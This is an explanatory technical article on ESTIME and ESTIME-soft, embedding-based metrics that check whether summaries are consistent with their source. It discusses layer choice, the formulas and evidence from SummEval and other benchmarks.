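The choice of layer affects the score more than anything else Vasilyev and Bohannon varied. They computed ESTIME from different layers and correlated each version with the SummEval ratings of consistency, relevance, coherence and fluency. The correlations rise steeply up to layer 5 or 7, depending on which quality is rated, and then change slowly through the middle of the model. They peak around layer 21 and drop sharply by layer 24, the last. For consistency, Spearman's $\rho$ is 0.374 at layer 12, 0.404 at layer 21 and 0.358 at layer 24.

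Some of the early rise is unavoidable because every masked position starts from the same symbol, so the vectors hold almost nothing to match on until the first layers bring in information from the surrounding text. That seems to happen quickly. *Jump to Conclusions* used a trained linear map to recover more than a quarter of BERT's final predictions for masked tokens from layer 3. Vasilyev and Bohannon say they have no guess why the dependence on the layer is so strong at first and so weak in the middle.

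Vasilyev and Bohannon speculate about the reason for the drop after layer 21. BERT's training included two tasks, predicting hidden tokens and next-sentence prediction. Hugging Face's *BERT large model (cased)* describes the second task for a sibling of the model: BERT receives two passages and has to predict whether one followed the other in the original text. Vasilyev and Bohannon suggest that the layers up to 21 keep a lot of general information about the context, because both tasks need it and because each position has to be useful to the positions in the layers above. The last few layers would then specialize in predicting the hidden token.

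This would hurt ESTIME if it made different contexts look alike. For instance, BERT might guess the same city for both gaps after "mayor of" in the example source. Vectors that mainly represent the guess would then be similar at the two positions, even though one context is about a bridge and the other is about a market.

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, provide some independent support. They trained a model to predict hidden tokens and measured how much information its vectors held about individual tokens. When they replaced a token with a random one, information about the replacement declined from layer to layer while information about the original grew. They describe one stage in which the model encodes the context and another in which it predicts the token. Their model had no next-sentence task, so a model can turn towards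 prediction in its late layers without a second training task, and that part of Vasilyev and Bohannon's explanation may be unnecessary. Their model was also smaller than BERT-large, and the result can't show why the turning point should be at layer 21.

The early version of the paper presented results only for layers 12 and 24. Vasilyev and Bohannon added layer 21 because of its peak on SummEval, the same data on which they then report its performance, so it is unclear how far to trust the choice. They acknowledge the need for caution in picking the version that best fits human scores, but consider the choice "probably justified" because all four qualities peak there. However, the same experts rated the same summaries for all four qualities, so the four peaks are not independent evidence. In a different test, on human-written summaries with generated errors, layer 24 did slightly better than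 layer 21. Layer 21's advantage over layer 12 on consistency is only 0.03, so the method does not depend on using layer 21.

### The length of the vectors

ESTIME uses the dot product, while BERTScore uses the cosine. When Vasilyev and Bohannon switched ESTIME to the cosine by scaling the vectors to length 1, the correlations got worse and the peak around layer 21 almost disappeared.

The effect must come from the source vectors. The dot product is the cosine multiplied by the lengths of both vectors. For a given output token, the output vector's length is the same at every source position, so of the two lengths, only the source vector's can change which position scores highest. Suppose the output vector has length 1. A source position with a cosine of 0.80 and a length of 10 gives 8.0, while one with a cosine of 0.76 and a length of 11 gives 8.36. The second position scores higher, although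 its direction is less similar to the output vector's.

In the ESTIME paper, Vasilyev and Bohannon write that the lengths "could" carry all the information needed to create the peak. In their follow-up, they call the lengths solely responsible for it. The experiment shows that the peak depends on the lengths, but not that the lengths alone would produce a peak, because the dot product always combines them with the directions.

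It is unclear why longer source vectors should make better matches. The follow-up measured the lengths of masked embeddings across the layers and found them slightly greater in the articles than in the summaries. Vasilyev and Bohannon suggest that an article probably offers more related context for each token. If related context does lengthen a vector, the dot product would favor source positions where the surrounding text gives a lot of information about the masked token, which might make the matches more reliable. This explanation is speculative, and so is the suggestion it rests on. It also fits poorly with the idea that the top layers lose general information about the context, because such a loss would presumably affect the directions of the vectors as well and leave some trace of the peak after scaling.

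### Smaller changes

A smaller model, *bert-base-uncased*, gave slightly weaker correlations. Vasilyev and Bohannon stretched its curve to twice the length to compare its 12 layers with the large model's 24. The stretched curve has the same early rise, slow middle and late drop, but all three are less sharp. The researchers find it puzzling that these features are more distinct in the larger model. The two models' training also hid words in different ways, so we can't attribute the difference to size alone.

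Another experiment left out determiners such as "the" and "a", both as output tokens to check and as competing matches in the source. This made almost no difference, least of all for consistency, even though determiners are so frequent that they might have added many meaningless alarms. In the table above, "the" raises no alarm because grammar alone nearly determines what belongs in the gap, and the same may be true of most determiners in real summaries.

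Finally, Vasilyev and Bohannon considered counting every source position that beats the positions with the same token, instead of adding at most one alarm per output token:

$$N_w = \sum_{i:\; t_i\in T}\;\; \sum_{\gamma:\; t'_\gamma\neq t_i} H\!\left(e_i\cdot e'_\gamma - s(i)\right).$$

For "York" in Output A, both counts give 1, because only "Leeds" has a larger dot product. But suppose "York" occurred in the source only in a photo credit, unrelated to mayors or bridges. Dozens of source positions might then have a larger dot product than that one, and $N_w$ would add dozens of points for a single wrong name. Vasilyev and Bohannon preferred the simple count because, they argue, the number of such positions is large and may be fairly arbitrary when an output token doesn't fit its context. The simple count avoids this problem by treating all mismatches alike, so a harmless synonym counts as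 much as the wrong city.

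## How can the same-token test be made graded?

ESTIME-soft finds matches the same way as ESTIME, but replaces the yes-or-no test on each pair with a degree of similarity. Vasilyev and Bohannon introduced it in *Consistency and Coherence from Points of Contextual Similarity* because ESTIME, in principle, only works on summaries that share most of their vocabulary with the source. They expected this to become a problem for future summarizers and for checking arbitrary claims against a text, since such claims may use few of the source's words, leaving ESTIME little to test.

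### The formula

ESTIME-soft uses two kinds of vectors from two different models. Masked contextual embeddings from *bert-large-uncased-whole-word-masking*, the model ESTIME uses, determine the best match $\beta(i)$ of every output token. The program then looks up the raw embeddings of the output token and its match in a second model, *bert-base-uncased*, and computes their cosine. With $r(t)$ for the raw embedding of token $t$ and $N$ for the number of output tokens, the score is

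$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos\!\left(r(t_i),\, r(t'_{\beta(i)})\right).$$

Raw embeddings suit the second step because they ignore context. Context was already used to choose the source position, so this step only needs to compare the two words. The two models can be combined because they use the same vocabulary and split a text into the same tokens.

Three things change from ESTIME:

| | ESTIME | ESTIME-soft |
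|---|---|---|
| Output tokens checked | only those that occur in the source | all |
| Result for a pair of different tokens | one alarm | cosine of their raw embeddings |
| Total | number of alarms (lower is better) | average over the output (higher is better) |

A token has a cosine of 1 with itself, so only mismatches lower the score:

$$S = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\; t_i \neq t'_{\beta(i)}} \left(1-\cos\!\left(r(t_i),\, r(t'_{\beta(i)})\right)\right).$$

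If all mismatches had the same cosine, $S$ would rank outputs by their share of mismatched tokens, and the raw embeddings would add nothing. The embeddings help only as far as they separate minor mismatches, such as near-synonyms, from serious ones.

The range available for grading is narrower than the formula suggests. *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors* (Luisto, 2025) reports the cosine between every pair of raw embeddings in several models. In *bert-base-uncased*, the average is 0.44, and the middle half of the pairs lie between 0.38 and 0.51. Replacing a word with an arbitrary other word therefore typically loses about 0.56 of a token's credit, not all of it. The loss varies by model, and would be about 0.70 in *bert-large-uncased*, where the average cosine is 0.30. For *bert-base-uncased*, one could rescale the score as BERTScore does, by subtracting 0.44 and dividing by 0.56,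 without changing the ranking of the outputs.

### Why the two steps measure similarity differently

The matching step keeps ESTIME's dot product, which gave better results than the cosine. The comparison of the two words uses the cosine because the dot product of a vector with itself is its squared length, so a correctly copied token's score would depend on the length of its vector. Luisto measured these lengths and found that a quarter of the raw vectors in *bert-base-uncased* are shorter than 1.26 and a quarter are longer than 1.53. A correctly copied token would score about 1.6 at the first length and 2.3 at the second. Two different tokens of length 1.53 would need a cosine of only about 0.67 to reach 1.6, so a wrong word could score as high as a correct one. With the cosine, every copied token scores exactly 1, and no mismatch can score higher.

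### Scoring Output A a third time

In Output A ("The mayor of York opened the bridge on Monday"), eight of the nine words have a best match with the same word, and "York" matches "Leeds". Suppose the raw embeddings of "York" and "Leeds" have a cosine of 0.60. That would be high for two random tokens but seems plausible for two English cities. The score is then

$$S = \frac{8 + 0.60}{9} \approx 0.956.$$

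ESTIME gave this output one alarm. The ESTIME-soft score is almost the same as the 0.96 from BERTScore in the earlier example, but its whole loss comes from "York". BERTScore lost a little on every word, and "York" accounted for less than a third of the total loss. A user who looks at the individual pairs in ESTIME-soft can therefore find the error as easily as with ESTIME, although the average alone looks harmless.

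Partial credit can favor the more misleading of two errors. If the output had said "The mayor of sandwich opened the bridge on Monday" and the cosine of "sandwich" and "Leeds" were 0.44, the score would be 0.938. ESTIME-soft would then treat the wrong city as the smaller error, even though it could easily mislead readers, whereas most would notice "sandwich".

Averaging over the $N$ output tokens removes ESTIME's tendency to penalize long outputs, but it also dilutes real errors. If Output A were part of a 60-token summary that otherwise copied the source, the score would be $1 - 0.40/60 \approx 0.993$, while ESTIME would still count one alarm. A threshold of 0.97 would catch the error in Output A alone but miss it in the 60-token summary.

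Outputs B and C now get a full check as well. "Derby" presumably matches "Leeds", and "inaugurated" matches "opened". The accurate Output C therefore scores higher than the inaccurate Output B only if the raw embeddings of the two verbs are more similar than those of the two cities.

### Mixing layers

ESTIME takes the embeddings of both texts from the same layer. Vasilyev and Bohannon also tried different layers, such as layer 12 for the output and layer 21 for the source, and plotted heatmaps of the scores' correlations with the SummEval ratings. A 24-layer model allows 576 combinations, 24 of which use the same layer for both texts.

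The dot product of vectors from two different layers is well defined because, as Luisto explains, a vector normally keeps the same number of entries throughout a model of this kind. It may not be useful, though. If each layer represented context in its own way, only layer pairs on or near the diagonal of the heatmap, where the two layers are the same or close neighbors, would give good matches.

Vasilyev and Bohannon found useful information in all but several of the lowest layers. The best layers for consistency and fluency were just below the top, which agrees with the earlier peak at layer 21.

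ESTIME-soft has a broader plateau than ESTIME: more of its layers give nearly the best result. The formula suggests a reason. When a change of layer moves a best match from "opened" to "closed", ESTIME's count changes by one alarm. The graded score changes only by 1 minus the cosine of the two words, divided by the length of the output, so small changes in matching affect it less. Because hundreds of combinations were tested on the same 1,600 summaries, the single best result is probably partly due to chance, but a wide region of good results is much less likely to be.

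The heatmaps showed a more complicated pattern for coherence and relevance than for consistency and fluency. SummEval's coherence rating is about how well the sentences fit together as a whole, and its relevance rating is about whether the summary picks out the important content. Vasilyev and Bohannon describe consistency and fluency as qualities that concern local details of the text. It makes sense that these local qualities follow the simpler pattern, because the score is computed one token and one match at a time. Its formula doesn't represent the order of the sentences or the importance of what they report, so any correlation with coherence or relevance must be indirect.

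### Do the matches keep the source's order?

Both scores use the best match only to look up a word and then discard its position. Vasilyev and Bohannon also built a measure that does the opposite. It ignores the words and asks whether the best matches appear in the source in the same order as the output tokens they belong to. This amounts to Kendall's $\tau$ applied inside a single summary, with pairs of tokens instead of pairs of summaries:

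$$C = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j} \mathrm{sgn}\big(\beta(j)-\beta(i)\big),$$

where sgn is 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. $C$ is 1 if the matches always move forward through the source and −1 if they always move backward.

$C$ can be negative even when every word of the output is correct. An output might repeat the two sentences of the example source in reverse order, with York's market first and Leeds's bridge second. If every word is matched to its own counterpart, the matched positions run from 10 to 18 and then from 1 to 9. Of the 153 pairs of words, the 72 within a sentence are in order and the 81 that span both sentences are not, so $C$ is −9/153, or about −0.06.

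Using this as a measure of coherence assumes that the source's order is right. That is often reasonable for news, but a summary may have good reasons to depart from it, such as telling events in the order they happened. Conversely, a summary made of unrelated sentences copied in their original order would score close to 1.

The measure's $\tau$ with the human coherence ratings is 0.20 to 0.22. Steen and Markert (2022), in *How to Find Strong Summary Coherence Measures?*, give grounds for caution about values of this size. They correlated SummEval's coherence ratings with two scores that have nothing to do with the coherence of a particular summary. One was simply the number of capital letters, and it reached a $\tau$ of 0.19, because only three of the 17 systems in their version of the data produce capitals at all. The other gave 1 to every summary from a system derived from a pretrained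 transformer and 0 to the rest, and it reached 0.31. Part of this came from the many ties in the two scores. When Steen and Markert added a little noise to break the ties, the values fell to 0.11 and 0.20. (They correct for ties differently from Vasilyev and Bohannon, so the comparison is only rough.)

An uncased BERT doesn't distinguish capital letters from lowercase, but the order measure could still reflect which system wrote a summary. A system that copies sentences in their original order will score near 1 on almost every article, whether or not the sentences fit together. If human raters happen to prefer or dislike the output of such systems, the measure will correlate with their ratings for that reason alone. Steen and Markert recommend computing the correlation separately among the summaries of each system and then averaging. On this test, their two meaningless scores dropped to about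 zero. A classifier that they trained to tell intact summaries from ones with shuffled sentences dropped to 0.26, from 0.39 on all the summaries together. The same test would show how much of the order measure's correlation of 0.20 to 0.22 reflects differences between individual summaries.

Vasilyev and Bohannon also tried a local version, which considers only pairs of output tokens that are close together. With $d$ for the largest distance allowed and $n_d$ for the number of pairs within it, one can write it as

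$$C_d = \frac{1}{n_d}\sum_{0<j-i\le d} \mathrm{sgn}\big(\beta(j)-\beta(i)\big).$$

In the output with the reversed sentences, 48 pairs of words are at most three positions apart, and only 6 of them have one word in each sentence. $C_3$ is therefore 0.75, although $C$ was slightly negative. The order of the sentences barely affects the local version, which mostly measures whether each phrase follows a passage of the source.

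The results at different distances support the view that consistency is local, meaning that the order of nearby matches matters more than the order of distant ones. This makes sense even though the measure doesn't use the words themselves. A phrase whose neighboring tokens match neighboring source positions in the same order is probably retelling one passage. If the matches jump around, the phrase may be combining several passages or may have no real counterpart in the source, and both make an error more likely.

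But a phrase can follow its source passage perfectly and still contain the wrong word. In Output A, "York" replaces "Leeds", but the tokens still match consecutive tokens in the first sentence of the source, so both $C$ and $C_d$ are 1, the best possible value.

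## How well do the scores agree with human judgement?

Nearly all the evidence about ESTIME, and all of it about ESTIME-soft, comes from one set of human ratings, SummEval. The studies date from 2020 to 2022 and the summarizers in SummEval from 2017 to 2019, so we can infer little from the results about how well the scores would work on text from current language models.

### The SummEval ratings

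Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, randomly drew 100 articles from the test portion of CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news articles with human-written summaries. They gathered ratings for 16 systems and later added a 17th, so some papers report results on 1,600 summaries and others on 1,700. *Play the Shannon Game With Language Models* (2021) lists one baseline that copies the article's first three sentences, three other systems that select passages from it, and 13 that write new text.

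Raters scored each summary from 1 to 5 on consistency, relevance, coherence and fluency. A consistent summary contains only statements that the article entails, and raters were instructed to penalize invented facts. Fluency is the quality of individual sentences.

Five crowd workers and three experts rated every summary. The experts had all written about summarization, two in conference papers and one in a thesis. The two groups' average ratings were almost uncorrelated. The experts gave one accurate but repetitive summary 5 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency. The crowd workers gave it 3.2 and 2.8, apparently mistaking bad style for factual error. Later studies have mostly used the expert ratings.

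The experts didn't agree well at first either. Their agreement was 0.41, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It rose to 0.71 after a second round, in which they rechecked large disagreements and could see each other's scores. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that the second round may have pulled the ratings towards the average.

Most of the consistency ratings are very high, with 12 of the 17 systems averaging between 4.82 and 4.99. Only two average below 4. One was trained with an objective that rewarded new phrasing (3.27), and the other was GPT-2 without any training for the task (3.40). Many of the human-written summaries contain links or teasers for other articles, so they average 4.47, lower than 14 of the systems.

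### ESTIME and ESTIME-soft

On the 1,600 summaries, ESTIME at layer 21 had a Spearman's $\rho$ of 0.404 with the average expert rating for consistency. SUPERT, which picks important sentences from the source and uses them in place of a reference, was the next best measure in Vasilyev and Bohannon's comparison, at 0.297. No other measure got above 0.21.

ESTIME's Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.200 is more than half the maximum possible on this dataset. Because many ratings are tied, even a perfect metric would reach a Tau-c of only about 0.35.

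ESTIME-soft did about as well as ESTIME on the 1,700 summaries, with a $\rho$ of 0.40 compared with 0.39. Chance alone could move either figure by about 0.02, so the difference means little. A large difference would have been surprising, because these summaries contain few new words and ESTIME already checks most of their tokens. The correlation with relevance rose more, from 0.15 to 0.25, while the one with fluency fell slightly, from 0.38 to 0.36. Vasilyev and Bohannon take the overall pattern as a sign that ESTIME-soft makes better use of context, but they add that nobody should use such a measure to judge relevance. Most of the computation goes into the masked embeddings, which both scores share, so a user can compute the two together with little extra computation.

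ESTIME's correlation with fluency on the 1,600 summaries was 0.399, almost the same as with consistency, so it is hard to tell which quality the score measures. The two systems with the lowest consistency ratings also have the lowest fluency ratings, so any score that is low for those two systems will correlate with both. ESTIME could also respond to bad grammar directly, since a misplaced word that occurs elsewhere in the article is likely to raise an alarm.

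### BERTScore with references and with the source

BERTScore correlated very weakly with consistency in the same comparison, with a $\rho$ of 0.06 for precision, 0.11 for F1 and 0.16 for recall. But Vasilyev and Bohannon computed BERTScore against 11 human-written references for each article, while ESTIME used the article itself. Their tables don't include results for source-based BERTScore, so we can't conclude from them that embedding similarity fails to detect inconsistency or that ESTIME's same-token test makes the difference.

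Son and colleagues computed both versions on the same 1,600 summaries. BERTScore precision had a $\tau$ of 0.041 with consistency when they used references and 0.266 when they used the article. They evidently treat ties differently from Vasilyev and Bohannon, so the 0.266 can't be compared with ESTIME's 0.200. The source-based version had a $\rho$ of about 0.34. The choice of text to compare with the summary, rather than the method of comparison, therefore explains most of the gap between BERTScore and ESTIME.

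Deng, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Compression, Transduction, and Creation*, provide a second measurement. Their method is often called CTC, after the initials of the title. They define one quantity, the alignment of an output with its source, and estimate it in three ways. Each output token gets a number $\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1, the confidence that the source supports its information, and the consistency score is the average:

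$$\mathrm{consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i .$$

The first estimate uses embedding matching, which makes the average the same as source-based BERTScore precision.

The second is a trained tagger that labels each output token as supported or not. Its training data was labeled automatically. For the news summaries, the researchers used a simple program to extract sentences from each article, paraphrased them with a language model, and deleted random phrases. Another model, BART, filled the gaps without access to the article. The tagger learned to label BART's words as unsupported and all the others as supported. Some of these labels must be wrong, because BART sometimes fills a gap with a word that the article supports.

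The third estimate is a regression model. It learns from the same data but predicts the average directly, without scoring individual tokens.

The table collects the results for consistency on the 1,600 SummEval summaries.

| Score | Output compared with | Spearman's $\rho$ | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained tagger | source | 0.43 | Deng and colleagues |
| ESTIME, layer 21 | source | 0.40 | Vasilyev and Bohannon |
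| Regression model | source | 0.39 | Deng and colleagues |
| Embedding matching, BERT-base | source | 0.37 | Deng and colleagues |
| BERTScore precision, RoBERTa-large | source | 0.34 | Son and colleagues |
| Embedding matching, RoBERTa-large | source | 0.32 | Deng and colleagues |
| BERTScore recall, RoBERTa-large | references | 0.16 | Vasilyev and Bohannon |
| BERTScore precision, RoBERTa-large | references | 0.06 | Vasilyev and Bohannon |

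Small differences between rows from different papers don't mean much. For example, Vasilyev and Bohannon report 0.30 for SUPERT, while Deng and colleagues report 0.33 on the same summaries, presumably because they used different settings.

ESTIME's lead over plain matching is therefore modest, and part of it may come from using layer 21, which Vasilyev and Bohannon chose based on SummEval itself. At layer 12, ESTIME's $\rho$ was 0.374, the same as for matching with BERT-base. Masking and the same-token test catch the error in Output A, which BERTScore barely detects, but any gain they bring on SummEval is small enough that it could come from a lucky choice of settings.

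The benefit of training is clearest for the tagger, because it and one version of the embedding matching both use RoBERTa-large. Training raised the correlation with human judgement from 0.32 to 0.43. The regression model, which builds on a version of BERT-base, correlated almost no better than matching with BERT-base.

Deng and colleagues also used QAGS, a smaller set of human judgements. On its CNN/DailyMail summaries, all three methods agreed with the human judgements about equally well, scoring between 0.52 and 0.56. On its BBC summaries, which reword the article more, embedding matching did far worse than the tagger.

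### How much of the agreement comes from copying?

A score can correlate with consistency on SummEval without detecting any wrong words. Systems that copy whole sentences rarely misstate the article, and their summaries get nearly perfect consistency ratings. Son and colleagues tested a measure based only on how many of a summary's four-word sequences don't occur in the article. When negated, it correlated with consistency at $\rho = 0.28$, well above BERTScore computed against references and not far below BERTScore computed against the source.

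The local order measure from Vasilyev and Bohannon's second paper never compares the words. At layer 21, its Tau-c with consistency was just over 0.18 for windows of up to 15 tokens. On the same 1,700 summaries, ESTIME reached 0.19 and ESTIME-soft 0.20. Vasilyev and Bohannon point out that the scores that do compare words correlate better with consistency, as one would expect, but the difference is only one or two hundredths.

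This is awkward for ESTIME because its second step exists to compare the words. If a measure that ignores the words gets nine tenths of ESTIME's correlation, then a score can do well on SummEval mostly by recognizing summaries that follow the source closely. ESTIME may still detect wrong words, but SummEval is a poor dataset for testing whether it does.

### Comparing whole systems

ESTIME does less well, relative to other measures, when researchers average over the 100 articles and compare the 16 systems. These are Vasilyev and Bohannon's system-level correlations with consistency:

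| Measure | Compared with | Spearman's $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| SummaQA (probability version) | source | 0.91 |
| ROUGE-3 | references | 0.89 |
| BERTScore recall | references | 0.89 |
| SUPERT | source | 0.83 |
| ESTIME, layer 21 | source | 0.82 |
| BERTScore precision | references | −0.33 |

SummaQA hides names and other entities in the source and tests how well a question-answering model can recover them from the summary. ROUGE-3 counts three-word sequences that the summary shares with the references. For individual summaries, ROUGE-3's correlation with human judgement was only $\rho = 0.15$.

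With 16 data points, the order of the top five is very uncertain. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval around ESTIME's 0.82 is about 0.5 to 0.9. The systems are also hard to rank because most of them differ by a few hundredths of a point in average consistency rating.

In Son and colleagues' results, BERTScore precision agrees closely with human judgement when it is computed against the source article, with a system-level $\rho$ of 0.90. When BERTScore is computed against references instead, $\rho$ is −0.34.

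A measure of copying can also correlate strongly with consistency at this level. Fabbri and colleagues measured the average length of the copied passage that each summary word belongs to. Across the systems, this length had a $\tau$ of 0.65 with consistency. ESTIME had a $\tau$ of 0.63, calculated on one fewer system. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that word-overlap metrics may correlate well with consistency because most of these systems reword the source so little.

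### Summaries with generated errors

Vasilyev and Bohannon also ran a test in which copying could not help. They took 2,000 human-written summaries from CNN/DailyMail and introduced three errors into a duplicate of each. For each error, their program hid a random word and replaced it with BERT's most probable prediction other than the original word. They labeled the originals 1 and the altered versions 0, then correlated each measure with the labels over all 4,000 texts.

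The method needs no rules about what counts as an error, and the altered text usually stays fluent. But some of the changes aren't factual errors. If the program hides "Monday" in "The mayor of Leeds opened the bridge on Monday", BERT might replace it with "Sunday", which would make the sentence false. If the program hides "opened", BERT might replace it with "inaugurated", and the sentence would still be true. Other replacements damage only the grammar or flow. Vasilyev and Bohannon made three changes per summary so that at least one was likely to be a factual error.

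ESTIME's correlation with the labels was 0.138 at layer 12, 0.163 at layer 21 and 0.169 at layer 24. SUPERT had the next highest correlation, 0.107, and the remaining measures were between 0.04 and 0.08. Vasilyev and Bohannon couldn't use BERTScore or ROUGE, which need references, because the human-written summaries were themselves being scored. They could have used source-based BERTScore but didn't include it.

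ESTIME can miss many of these errors by design, because it skips any replacement word that doesn't occur in the article. The number of alarms can even fall if the original word had been a false alarm. Such an error can raise the count only indirectly, by changing the context of the surrounding words.

These correlations can't be set directly against the 0.404 from SummEval, for several reasons:

- Half of the texts are "bad" by construction and the labels are yes or no, while SummEval has ratings from 1 to 5 with most summaries at the top.
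- People word their summaries more freely than the SummEval systems did, so accurate summaries probably raise more false alarms.
- The labels are less reliable. Some altered summaries contain no factual error, and some originals do contain unsupported material, as the experts found when they rated human-written summaries from the same collection.
- The correlation pools all 4,000 texts. It compares an altered summary mostly with unrelated originals, whose length and style may affect the number of alarms more than three changed words do.

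The first of these differences can be removed by converting to AUC. If the labels are yes or no, a share $p$ of the outputs is bad, and the score has few ties, then

$$\rho = (2\,\mathrm{AUC}-1)\sqrt{3p(1-p)} .$$

For the generated errors, $p$ is 0.5 and the square root is about 0.87, so ESTIME's 0.163 corresponds to an AUC of 0.59 and SUPERT's 0.107 to 0.56. Both are only a little above the chance level of 0.50.

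If every SummEval summary with an average rating below 5 is treated as inconsistent, $p$ is about 0.18 and the square root is about 0.67. ESTIME's correlation of 0.404 then corresponds to an AUC of roughly 0.80. This is an approximation because it ignores differences among ratings below 5.

A drop from 0.80 to 0.59 would be expected if ESTIME's result on SummEval depended heavily on copying. An altered summary copies almost as much as its original, so only the changed words can reveal the change. But noisier labels and freer wording would also lower the AUC, and the experiment can't separate these causes. A fairer test of sensitivity would compare each altered summary with its original and count how often the number of alarms goes up.

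The test may also favor ESTIME, because one version of BERT generated the errors and another was used to detect them. Vasilyev and Bohannon suspect that layer 24 did best here because it holds information useful for predicting words, which could help to detect a replaced word even when the replacement isn't a factual error.

### Eleven datasets instead of one

*TRUE* contains the broadest test of source-based BERTScore. It uses eleven datasets: five of summaries, three of dialogue responses, two of claims for fact-checking and one of paraphrases. Honovich and colleagues converted all human judgements to yes-or-no labels. For example, a SummEval summary counts as consistent only if all three experts gave it a 5. They computed BERTScore precision with a large DeBERTa model trained on entailment data, and always compared the output with its source.

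Its strongest competitors were entailment models and metrics based on question answering. One entailment metric, called ANLI after its training data, passes the whole source and the whole output to a model with 11 billion parameters. Another, SummaC, compares each output sentence with each source sentence and keeps the best result. The question-answering metric Q² generates questions about the output, answers them from the source, and checks whether the answers agree.

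| Metric | AUC on SummEval | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI (entailment) | 0.805 | 0.815 |
| SummaC (entailment) | 0.817 | 0.814 |
| Q² (question answering) | 0.788 | 0.807 |
| CTC | 0.760 | 0.794 |
| BERTScore precision | 0.772 | 0.714 |
| Word overlap (F1) | 0.614 | 0.638 |

The averages cover nine datasets. Honovich and colleagues left out the two fact-checking sets because SummaC's training data included examples from both.

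On SummEval, BERTScore was only two to five points behind the entailment and question-answering metrics, and slightly ahead of CTC. On average across the datasets, it was about ten points behind the three leading metrics and eight behind CTC. SummEval is therefore one of the datasets on which embedding matching does relatively well. ESTIME's converted AUC of 0.80 would put it level with the entailment models on SummEval, but BERTScore was also close to them there and fell further behind on other datasets.

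BERTScore's AUC varies a great deal between datasets. It was 0.879 on BEGIN, a set of dialogue responses, where it beat every other single metric, and 0.495, or chance level, on one set of BBC summaries. BEGIN is unusual because its consistent responses share far more words with the source than its inconsistent ones, and simple word overlap reached 0.864 there. BERTScore's average of 0.714 therefore doesn't predict how well it will do on a new kind of text.

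Model size explains only part of the gap. When Honovich and colleagues replaced the 11-billion-parameter entailment model with a much smaller one, the average fell to 0.768, still more than five points above BERTScore. BERTScore's average fell by only 1.3 points when it used the older RoBERTa-large. Averaging the scores of ANLI, SummaC and Q² gave 0.860, which suggests that these three make different mistakes.

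Errors in the human labels limit how high any metric can score. Honovich and colleagues checked 80 examples where all three leading metrics disagreed with the human label and found that 35 of the labels were wrong. In a random sample of 100 examples, 10 had wrong labels.

A good AUC also doesn't guarantee a useful detector. Honovich and colleagues chose the threshold for each metric that best balanced the two kinds of error on SummEval. BERTScore then classified 73.7% of the summaries correctly. Labelling every summary consistent would be correct 81.6% of the time, but would find no errors. No metric in the comparison, including the combination of three, exceeded 81.6% at its balanced threshold.

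### Who has tested ESTIME?

*TRUE* does not include ESTIME, and neither do the comparisons by Deng and colleagues or Son and colleagues. A brief search found no test of ESTIME or ESTIME-soft by anyone other than Vasilyev and Bohannon. Their comparisons leave out entailment models and the stronger question-answering metrics, so their claim that ESTIME beat other measures covers only a fairly weak set. Vasilyev and Bohannon say that a systematic comparison would have to include many more measures. They also argue that if such a simple method can outperform the others, there must be much better ones to find.

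The evidence is most limited for ESTIME-soft, because the paper that introduced it reports tests only on SummEval. Summaries in SummEval share most of their words with the source, so the result of 0.40 is almost no evidence of how well the method works on the low-overlap outputs it was made for.

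## What happens when the output uses words the source does not contain?

Outputs B and C each contain one word that is not in the source. Output B ("The mayor of Derby opened the bridge on Monday") replaces "Leeds" with the wrong city. Output C ("The mayor of Leeds inaugurated the bridge on Monday") replaces "opened" with a synonym. A good scoring method would penalize B but not C.

The similarities below are invented. The example assumes that the other eight words match their counterparts in the first source sentence, with an average BERTScore similarity of 0.97.

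| | Output B ("Derby") | Output C ("inaugurated") |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source support it? | no | yes |
| BERTScore: similarity of the new word to its best match | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| BERTScore precision | 0.958 | 0.956 |
| ESTIME: is the new word checked? | no | no |
| ESTIME: alarms | 0 | 0 |
| ESTIME-soft: cosine of the new word and its best match | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| ESTIME-soft score | 0.956 | 0.944 |

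ESTIME gives both outputs a perfect score because it skips the only word in each that needs checking. It scores Output B better than Output A, which gets an alarm for "York". Changing "York" to "Derby" removes the alarm without correcting the error.

Checking new words as well wouldn't solve the problem. "Derby" differs from its best match, "Leeds", and "inaugurated" differs from "opened", so the check would flag one word in each output.

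BERTScore lowers both outputs' scores slightly, and which one scores higher depends on two similarities that have little to do with accuracy. ESTIME-soft finds the right places in the source, but its ranking depends entirely on the raw embeddings. With the cosines in the table, the output with the wrong city scores higher than the one with the correct synonym.

### Can embeddings tell a synonym from a different city?

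City names appear in similar contexts, so their vectors are probably similar. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) shows the same effect for other words in GloVe, an older set of vectors with one fixed vector per word. The nearest neighbors of "east" were "west", "north" and "south", and those of "British" included "American" and "Australian". Replacing a word with one of these neighbors would usually make a true sentence false.

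The evidence on BERT's raw embeddings, which ESTIME-soft uses, is mixed. *How Can BERT Help Lexical Semantics Tasks?* (Wang, Cui and Zhang, 2019) compared them with human ratings of word pairs. On SimLex-999, where raters considered only similarity of meaning, the correlation was 0.49 for BERT and 0.35 for skip-gram, an older method. On a set of pairs rated for looser relatedness, it was 0.43 for BERT and 0.54 for skip-gram. BERT's raw embeddings therefore seem to capture similarity of meaning better than skip-gram's do.

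Words rated as similar in SimLex-999 are not always interchangeable. In an error analysis by Mrkšić and colleagues, "cat" and "lion" appear among the pairs that people ranked far higher than the vectors did, which puts them in the more similar half of the list. But a summary that replaced "cat" with "lion" would be wrong. A good correlation on this test therefore can't show that the vectors separate synonyms from other words of the same kind.

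Individual pairs can also go badly wrong. Wang and colleagues give the raw embeddings of "murder" and "manslaughter" a cosine of 0.37, although people rated the pair 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. "Board" and "recommendation", which people rated 0.45, had a cosine of 0.30. ESTIME-soft would thus give a near-synonym only 0.07 more credit than a loosely related word, and in a 60-token summary the difference would be about 0.001. (Since Wang and colleagues don't specify which 12-layer BERT they used, the exact values may differ in ESTIME-soft's model.)

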